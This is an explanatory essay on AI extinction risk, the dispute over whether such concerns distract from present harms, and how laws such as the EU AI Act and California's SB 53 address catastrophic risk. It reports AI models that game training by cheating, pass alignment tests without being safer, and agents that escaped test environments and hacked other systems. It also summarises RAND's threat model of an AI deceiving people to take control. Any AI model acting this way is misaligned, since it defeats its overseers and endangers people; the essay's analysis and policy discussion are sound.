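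The period an estimate covers matters too. Ord's estimate for AI is also 10 percent, but over a century. He put the chance of human-level AGI by 2120 at 50 percent and the chance of existential catastrophe if it arrived at 20 percent, then multiplied the two. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1 percent per decade, a tenth of Hubinger's figure.

With 8 billion people alive, a ten percent chance of human extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. The extinction Hubinger fears would be permanent, but it would come within ten years, so nearly all of those deaths would be of people alive today. Someone who cares nothing for later generations therefore has almost as much reason as a longtermist to ask whether the estimate is right.

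### Could AI kill everyone?

These percentages don't show how everyone would die. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND looked for possible ways, and Vermeer describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

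Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive, because the population is so spread out and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Engineered diseases are a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would still have to find the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

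Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need to do four things to succeed:

- adopt extinction as a goal
- gain control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing
- keep operating after human society had collapsed

These requirements make extinction much harder to cause than it may first appear. But an AI that could deceive people for years could probably also gain control of factories more easily, so multiplying the four probabilities as if they were independent would understate the danger. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident, but opposes stopping AI development because people would give up its benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe.

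Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI would not have to hurry to find the survivors, because once people had lost control, they would probably never regain it. This is a good answer to the problem of isolated communities, but it assumes the AI has already taken over, which is the step that most needs explaining.

How much the findings matter depends on how much weight one gives to future people. If only living people count, a disease that kills 99.99 percent of them is almost as bad as one that kills everyone. To a longtermist, the 800,000 survivors could make an enormous difference, because Vermeer estimates that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

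### Low risk now, higher risk soon

Evaluators have reached much more reassuring conclusions about existing models. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

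The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

A risk that is low because models are weak will not stay low if the models become stronger. In November, after seeing much more of Anthropic's private data, METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR also concluded that AI development at Anthropic, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check this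 result because Anthropic withheld the most important evidence.

Hubinger's estimate is compatible with METR's. According to MyJoyOnline, Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about AI that might soon be able to improve itself. If the risk were 0.1 percent in the first year, reaching 10 percent over the decade would require a little over 1 percent in each of the other nine years.

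People could lose control of AI without a long period of visible warning, so Andrew Ng's comparison of such worries to overpopulation on Mars is a poor one. Nobody lives on Mars, a colony would take a long time to fill, and its residents would notice the crowding well before it became dangerous. Mother Jones reports that people who fear a rogue superintelligence used to expect it in perhaps a decade and now expect it within a few years. They may be wrong, since many of their premises remain contested.

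Ng's comparison is weaker now that researchers can study the problem in real systems. Christiano and Wiblin describe models that cheat to get high scores in training and sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalize the cheating. Researchers can test for this behavior and try to fix it, though it doesn't show that later models will try to take over.

### Are the probabilities just guesswork?

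Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes its title from the slang term for a person's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers criticizing apocalyptic environmental claims, distrust "seemingly precise" numbers and want people to examine the steps that would lead to disaster. They expect the new risks to closely resemble old ones, such as criminals and governments misusing powerful tools, and to need less sweeping remedies.

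Some of the people most worried about AI agree that the evidence is poor. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and considers it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. For example, when a model does well on an alignment test, researchers often cannot tell whether training has made it safer or has only taught it to pass. This is as much a problem for claims that the risk is negligible as for estimates of 10 percent.

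A common reply is that uncertainty is itself a reason for caution. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. The chance of extinction would be lower than 1 percent, since humanity might survive the technology. If the technology had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the overall risk would be 0.1 percent and the expected loss 8 million deaths, which is still very large.

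But uncertainty alone cannot justify the 1 percent. If people listed a hundred disasters they could not rule out and gave each a 1 percent chance of being the one that ended humanity this decade, they would be treating extinction as certain. Giving AI a 1 percent chance requires some positive evidence, such as rapid progress in AI research or models that deceive their developers.

It often helps to ask how low the risk would have to be to change a decision. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious method, spending $10 billion on AI safety and governance is worthwhile if it lowers the risk this decade by 1 in 50,000, or 0.002 percentage points. If the risk is 10 percent, the spending has to remove 1/5,000 of it. If the risk is 0.1 percent, it has to remove 1/50, and at 0.001 percent the spending would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of the risk. Someone who opposes the spending because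 10 percent is a guess therefore has to argue either that the true risk is thousands of times smaller or that the money would do almost nothing to reduce it.

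## Whether long-term concerns draw attention from present harms

Whether governments should spend $10 billion on AI safety and governance also depends on where the money would come from. If it were taken from work against present harms, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fraud, the people suffering those harms would get less help in exchange for the reduction in risk. Critics have long made what researchers call the distraction argument, which is that warnings about superintelligence already draw attention and resources away from the damage AI is doing now.

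### The argument from 2016 to 2026

Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, argued in a 2016 New York Times opinion piece, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, that "hand-wringing" over long-term AI risks was a distraction from real problems. Crawford wrote that warnings by people such as Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". Crawford's main example of a real problem was discrimination built into the algorithms that categorize people, which might already be increasing inequality at work and in the courts.

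The argument spread in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause in some AI development, and in May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sætra and Danaher (2023) collected some of the replies in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. Mark Riedl pointed out that research funding and attention are limited. Ryan Calo, a legal scholar, wanted people to focus on privacy, bias and environmental effects because these "are actually happening". Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. The editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes their editorial as an example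 of critics who want to push the question into the distant future.

Some later versions of the argument are milder. AlgorithmWatch complained in 2025 that AGI and superintelligence receive "outsized attention" when highly capable models already need urgent governance. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarizes the argument as a claim about talent, funding and attention. It adds the idea of "deferred justice", in which marginalized communities must wait for fair treatment until someone has dealt with speculative risks. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the wider dispute as a struggle over scarce resources, including money, public awareness and preparedness.

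Put precisely, the argument has four steps:

1. Some resource, such as research money, is limited.
2. Warnings about catastrophe increase the amount that goes to preventing it.
3. At least part of the increase comes from work on present harms.
4. That part would have done more good where it was.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Suppose concern about catastrophe attracts an extra $10 million, and a fraction *k* of this comes from work on present harms. If *k* is 0.3, that work loses $3 million. If *k* is zero, the money came from somewhere else, perhaps a donor who would otherwise have paid for cancer research. *k* could also be negative, because someone who starts to worry about one danger from AI may come to worry about others. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes this to be the usual case.

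None of the four steps depends on when the catastrophe would happen. Efforts to prevent a catastrophe in 2030 could take money away from research on bias just as easily as efforts to prevent one in 2100.

Bryson's complaint is about motives, so it needs separate evidence. A company might talk about extinction to avoid regulation and still be regulated, and a sincere scientist might unintentionally draw money away from research on bias.

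### Attention, money, time and agendas

Critics often speak of attention and resources together, but evidence about one resource says little about the others.

| Resource | What distraction would mean | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | People who hear about extinction care less about bias, or see fewer news stories about it | Experiments on readers, and counts of news coverage over time |
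| Funding | Donors or governments cut grants for work on present harms to pay for work on catastrophe | Grant records, with an estimate of what donors would otherwise have funded |
| Researchers' time | People who would have studied present harms study catastrophe instead | Career histories, and surveys of students choosing a subject |
| Regulators' agendas | Officials delay or drop rules on present harms | Records of bills, hearings and staff assignments |

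The best evidence so far is about what readers think. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part more than once.

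One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

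The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed average ratings. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
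| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In the third study, respondents in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

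One result fits the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third study did not reproduce this result. Judging by its reported *p*-value, the effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible, but one as large as in the second study looks unlikely.

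The argument also depends on attention being limited, which the ratings do not capture. A respondent could rate every danger a nine, but a newspaper's front-page space is limited. Hoes and Gilardi gave participants the headlines to read, so the experiments could not detect whether an editor would run a story about extinction instead of one about a faulty benefits algorithm. They also could not show the effects of years of such coverage.

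The experiments are even weaker evidence about funding and regulation. A member of the public can worry about two things at once, while a foundation that has already committed its budget must take money from one program to expand another. Officials may also respond to lobbyists or a minister's interests even when public opinion has not changed. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far when it concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

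Warnings of extinction may also do little to hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organizations, so they have practical knowledge but also a stake in the findings. The paper predates the public argument over Coxon's resignation in September 2026, and that argument may have changed how people respond.

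There is less evidence about funding. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced plans to give more than $200 million to work on present harms. Funding for this work did not collapse, but the foundations might have given more if nobody had been talking about extinction. To estimate *k*, researchers would need to compare donors who became interested in catastrophic risk with similar donors who did not.

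Official agendas from late 2023 provide evidence on both sides. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, so concern about catastrophe had not pushed them out. Days later, at the British government's AI Safety Summit, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth with democracy, rights and fairness. A summit has a fixed number of sessions, so including one subject displaces another. The organizers said that existing national and international processes were better places to deal with bias and misinformation. That is a good answer if those processes received enough time and staff, but the summit's program doesn't show whether they did.

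### Two studies of a divided research field

How researchers spend their time should be easier to study, because they publish their work. Two recent studies compare AI ethics, which mostly deals with present harms, with AI safety, which focuses on preventing advanced or unreliable systems from behaving dangerously.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety published up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They had an AI model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They counted scores of 1 or 2 as low.

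| Group | Engages with the other field | Combines the fields' concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4 percent of the total, excluding 19 whose full text was unavailable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the AI judge by scoring 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores. The higher figures are less reassuring than they look because the human scores were no longer independent of the model's.

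Mistakes by the judge affect the small groups much more than the large one. If 5 percent of the disengaged papers belonged in the other three groups, about 91 percent of all papers would still be disengaged, but the number in those three groups combined would double.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but they count any paper that doesn't discuss them. About 75 percent of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Many probably had no reason to, since a study of racial bias in mortgage decisions, for example, does not need to take a position on superintelligence.

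Open hostility is rare in these papers. The study classed only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers as radical confrontation, a category that includes arguing that attention to future existential threats hides the harms of existing systems. The dispute may be more hostile on social media and in the press, which the study did not cover.

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration among AI safety and ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, selected those containing at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They classified each paper as pure safety, pure ethics or mixed according to its keywords, and classified authors by their papers. Their collaboration network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

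Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within either the safety or the ethics community, significantly more than in randomized versions of the network. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are connected by a chain of five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels.

As further evidence that the link is fragile, they report that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two communities. But the figure is still 52.9 percent when the community labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, not from a division between safety and ethics.

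About half of the repeat authors (51 percent) also count as mixed, which is hard to reconcile with two closed camps. An author can get this label for a single ethics keyword in a long career of safety papers. Even so, the 83.1 percent figure depends heavily on how the calculation treats this large group.

The studies give good evidence that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart, but not that the two fields compete. Fields can work apart without competing, as botany and astronomy do, and two teams that work together every day can still compete for the same grant. To show competition, researchers would need evidence that growth in one field made the other smaller than it would otherwise have been. Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of pure safety papers (2,874) and pure ethics papers (2,959), so safety had not crowded ethics out of these conferences, but the count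 cannot show how many ethics papers there would have been without safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, and they accept that it may be a main cause of confrontation.

Separating the two fields causes problems even if *k* is zero. Researchers in both fields worry that benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to measure, and both groups want to understand how models reach their answers. If they do not read each other's work, they may solve the same problem twice. They may also undermine each other's work. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that some methods for reducing toxic language make models more biased against marginalized groups.

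### Proposals for common work

Several writers have tried to make the dispute less important instead of settling it. Baum, who named the two camps presentists and futurists, suggested dividing people instead into "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who want to build it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who care about society would then be on the same side. Baum also rewrote Crawford's opening paragraphs, replacing fear of superintelligence as the distraction with "intellectual triumphalism", the celebration of AI as a scientific achievement regardless of its effects on people.

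Baum proposed three kinds of joint work. People could encourage a norm that AI researchers take responsibility for the effects of what they build. They could do technical research that applies to both present and future AI, such as how to prevent unintended harm. They could also develop policy and government expertise that would remain useful as the technology changed. Baum expected present problems to be easier to start with because researchers and officials already care about them. Some people who began there might later come to care about future generations.

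This last hope could put presentists off, because it makes their cause sound like a way to recruit people for someone else's. The larger difficulty is that people can agree to benefit society and still disagree about how to divide a budget. Nearly every AI company now says it wants to benefit society, so the label also excludes fewer people than Baum intended.

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* gives each camp a reason to read the other's work. Futurists should care about present policies, research directions and collaborations because these could shape what happens later. Presentists could use the futurists' forecasts and contingency plans. Both points are sensible, but they show only that some work serves both near- and long-term aims, and much of the work on each side does not.

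Another proposal is to concentrate on the period in between. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) describe neglected "mid-term effects", in which AI transforms people and societies but remains mostly under human control. They would study these effects by looking at the people and organizations whose decisions shape AI, what they want and know, and how they react to one another. This approach avoids predicting the technology in detail.

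Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, hypothesized that there is an intermediate period that matters from both the presentist and the futurist points of view. Presentists already care about the debate over autonomous weapons, for example, and that debate would change if AI could reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians. Baum thought that existing AI could not do this but that medium-term AI might. Futurists have a reason to care about the medium term because that is when people will design the first human-level AI.

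Baum warned that the hypothesis could also fail if there is a "dead zone" in which the medium term is too uncertain for presentists and not important enough for futurists. Baum examined governance institutions, collective action, companies and the military, and found some support for the hypothesis but also unclear cases. Baum worked out what each side ought to find important, but did not ask people whether they agreed. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper, *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, notes that some military organizations already pay attention to long-term AI, so they may need less persuading than others.

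Baum defined long-term AI by ability, so the length of the medium term depends on when human-level AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, the medium term may last only a year or two, or not exist at all. Baum defined near-term AI as AI that exists or that developers clearly know how to build, and noted that this could also produce odd results, such as a B-52 bomber in the 2050s containing "near-term" AI because it still used today's algorithms. Parson and colleagues' definition holds up better because it describes AI's effects on society and who is in control, and it arguably fits the present.

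Sætra and Danaher suggest borrowing from corporate risk management. People would chart each risk by likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company can plan for both a spill next week and the collapse of its business model in twenty years, and its managers don't usually treat one as a distraction from the other. The chart would make disagreements easier to see, although "impact" again combines severity with duration.

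Some critics would refuse to fill in the chart. Sætra and Danaher note that many people see the choice of which risks to measure as itself political. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru has linked longtermism to eugenics. Someone who holds these views would think a shared chart gives undeserved respectability to people focused on existential risk.

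Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose a more modest "critical bridging" that would join research problems, leaving open whether the communities or their philosophies can or should come together. They suggest, among other things, studying how safeguards designed for different purposes interfere with each other, as in the case of toxic language. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference sessions and tests that a model passes only if it both resists manipulation and treats groups fairly. These ideas could reduce duplicated work but would do little about competition for money.

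### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on why

Stix and Maas take a method from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do and set aside the question of why. It suits urgent practical problems when the deeper disagreement is unlikely to end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example, because countries with very different philosophies accepted the same list of rights.

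Stix and Maas think a united group has more influence on governments than several quarreling ones. They point to the scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s, agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defenses. By contrast, a public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003 left people with a caricature of the field. A few chosen cases cannot show how often unity works, and the treaty had other causes, but officials plausibly find it easier to ignore experts who attack each other.

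For AI, they suggest policies on military uses, disinformation, the publication of research that others could misuse, and tools that manipulate what people see. Limits on manipulation would protect citizens' independence today and might also make it harder for a government to lock in its values.

Incident reporting shows how the method works, though it is not one of their examples. Suppose a legislature will vote on a bill requiring organizations to report serious AI incidents to a public agency within 30 days. Its supporters disagree about how likely extinction is and how much future generations count, and they will not settle either question before the vote. Someone who works on present harms can support the bill because people wrongly refused benefits need evidence to challenge the decision. Someone who fears a loss of control can support it because small failures may warn of a large one.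 They can do so without meeting or accepting each other's reasons.

There seems to be room for such an agreement. Among papers that bridge the two fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 from safety discuss public oversight, which includes auditing and incident reporting, but only 1 of the 21 from ethics does. These numbers are small. Ethics researchers have also written a lot about audits in papers that do not mention AI safety, so they may well support the policy without having discussed it with safety researchers.

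The agreement becomes harder to keep as the text becomes more specific.

| Question for the bill | What both sides can accept | Where they may split |
|---|---|---|
| What is an incident? | Death, serious injury or a major loss of rights | Whether to include a laboratory test in which a model evades its controls but hurts nobody, or thousands of small errors that are serious only in total |
| Who must report? | Large AI developers | Whether employers and welfare offices that use simple software must report too |
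| Who sees the reports? | An agency independent of the companies | Injured people need publication, but details of how a model helped to design a pathogen may have to stay secret |
| What can the agency do? | Investigate and require corrections | Whether its main power should be to order compensation or to halt the training of a model |

The drafters could avoid all four disputes by writing that developers "should report significant incidents responsibly", which everyone could sign because it doesn't specify what to report. Stix and Maas warn against vague agreements like this because they hide the disagreement without producing a policy. They also warn that these agreements can be brittle, since people who have not discussed their reasons cannot tell which new question will divide them.

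Here they are most likely to disagree about how the agency uses its staff. Suppose it receives 900 reports of wrongful decisions and 100 reports of laboratory near misses each year, and can investigate 100 cases. If it chooses in proportion to the number of reports, it will investigate 90 wrongful decisions and 10 near misses. If it ranks cases by the worst outcome each could have had, it may investigate all 100 near misses and no wrongful decisions. With a fixed staff, every investigation of one kind replaces one of the other, so *k* is 1 and the distraction argument applies in full.

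The bill could guarantee each kind of case half of the investigations and require the legislature to review the split after three years. Whether the two sides should accept this depends on what they could get separately. If each could win funding for only 30 investigations a year on its own, both would gain from sharing an agency that can do 100, since each would get 50. But if campaigners against biased decisions could have won funding for 80 by themselves, they would lose 30 investigations a year by sharing the agency, and they would be right to call it a distraction.

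## How long-term concerns enter law and company rules

A law on reporting AI incidents has to specify which companies must report and which of their models it covers. This is difficult when the model legislators fear most, a future superintelligence, doesn't exist yet. They usually regulate something they can already measure and that they expect to accompany the danger.

Lawmakers and companies turn long-term concerns about AI into rules in four steps. They choose a proxy for the system they fear, such as the computing power used to train a model. They then set a threshold, attach a duty to the models or companies above it, and arrange for someone to revise the threshold as the technology changes. California, for example, uses the number of operations in training as the proxy and sets the threshold at 10²⁶. The duties include publishing a safety plan, and a state department must recommend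 any needed revisions every year.

### When the proxy stops working

A rule of this kind fails if the proxy doesn't match the danger, either because legislators misunderstood the technology or because the technology later changed. Maas, in the review for the Institute for Law & AI, calls this "governance misspecification". One of Maas's examples is the US limit on computer exports in the 1990s, which became less and less effective at keeping computing power from the country's adversaries despite six revisions. It may also have harmed national security by holding back American technology companies. If computers double in speed every two years, they are 32 times faster after a decade, so a limit that once covered only exceptional machines soon covers ordinary ones.

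Another problem with AI thresholds is that the two reasons to revise them call for opposite changes. Suppose that training a model that can help design a pathogen takes 10²⁶ operations today, and that better methods halve this number every year. After three years, it would take 1.25 × 10²⁵. Suppose also that the number of operations used to train the largest models grows from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ in the same period. A legislature that wants to cover only the most advanced models should raise its threshold to about 10²⁷, while one that wants to keep covering the dangerous ability should lower it to 1.25 × 10²⁵. These thresholds differ by a factor of 80, and officials told only to keep the threshold up to date wouldn't know which one to choose.

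### Systemic risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has a category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs in it if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of July 2026, officials presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also put a model in the category because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The EU therefore treats computing power only as evidence of high-impact capabilities, whereas California makes it part of the definition.

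A voluntary code of practice describes one way for companies to meet their duties under the Act. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, or at least give companies a quick way to show that a model doesn't belong in the category. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" but sets no date, and the July 2026 text still has 10²⁵. The drafters also complained that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following the newest developments, which makes it less likely that anyone will notice when a change is necessary.

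According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code lists four risks that providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In 2009 most of the AAAI panel doubted that this was coming on a large scale, but companies that sign the code must now consider it before they put a model it covers on the market. The definition doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, so a company cannot postpone the assessment by arguing that its model is neither. It has to describe how a loss of control might happen, test the model, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and assess the risk again.

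Companies that sign the code sort most risks into tiers and must forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain their assumptions. This forecast is much easier to make than one of when AGI will arrive, because it concerns the company's own models and a level of risk the company has already described.

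European Union law may leave a gap before a model's release, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The code asks companies to manage risks throughout development, but it requires a full assessment only before release and at certain later points. A dangerous model that a company never released might therefore escape the law entirely. This question now matters in practice, because Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026), some lawyers think the research exemption protects such tests.

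The Commission may soon have to answer them. Since August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

### California's definition of catastrophe

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 was the first US law on the safety of frontier AI. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

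The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
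- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The statute requires both one of these acts and the risk of large-scale harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the acts alongside the deaths and damage, as if any one of them were enough.

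Developers of frontier models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most types of incident covered involve actual harm. But a company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody was hurt, if this shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. This is a sensible compromise on near misses, because companies would have less reason to run such tests if they had to report every deception the tests provoked. The rule also leaves companies to judge whether an unexpected deception has increased the risk enough to report.

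Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This covers part of the gap in Europe's rules, although the state sees only summaries and keeps them confidential.

California's yearly review covers only some of the ways the law could become outdated. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The department is meant to keep the law aimed at the frontier, so in the example of the two thresholds it would favor the higher number. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic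 risks, and that this may require another law. The review also doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

The law could also lose its force through federal action. In December 2025 President Trump issued an order against state regulation of AI, arguing that 50 different sets of rules are especially hard on start-ups (Federal Register, 2025). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that Congress nearly used last year's defense bill to override state AI laws but dropped the idea shortly before the bill passed. They thought this year's bill might bring another attempt.

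### Federal texts that name AGI and superintelligence

The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026, to prepare for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The committee must analyze how such systems might develop, what adversaries might do with them, and how commanders could override them. It must report to Congress by January 31, 2027.

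Lawfare points out that the law doesn't define AGI. This does little harm because nobody gains or loses a right under the law when AGI arrives. The committee can study several definitions and plan for all of them. A company that needed a license to build AGI would have a much stronger reason to object to the missing definition.

The committee's schedule and resources are bigger problems. It has no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. As of June 30, they had found no public sign that it existed, though the Pentagon doesn't have to announce it. The committee also expires on December 31, 2027. If Hassabis is right that AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2029, the committee will close before the system it was supposed to prepare for exists.

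Trump gave "superintelligence" a different legal use in September 2026, when Executive Order 14434 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. The term therefore includes spam filters. The order also gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new definition, which only Congress can turn into law.

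Maas notes that courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from the one experts use. If official documents call every AI system superintelligent for several years, a future law that uses the word without defining it could cover much more than its drafters intended.

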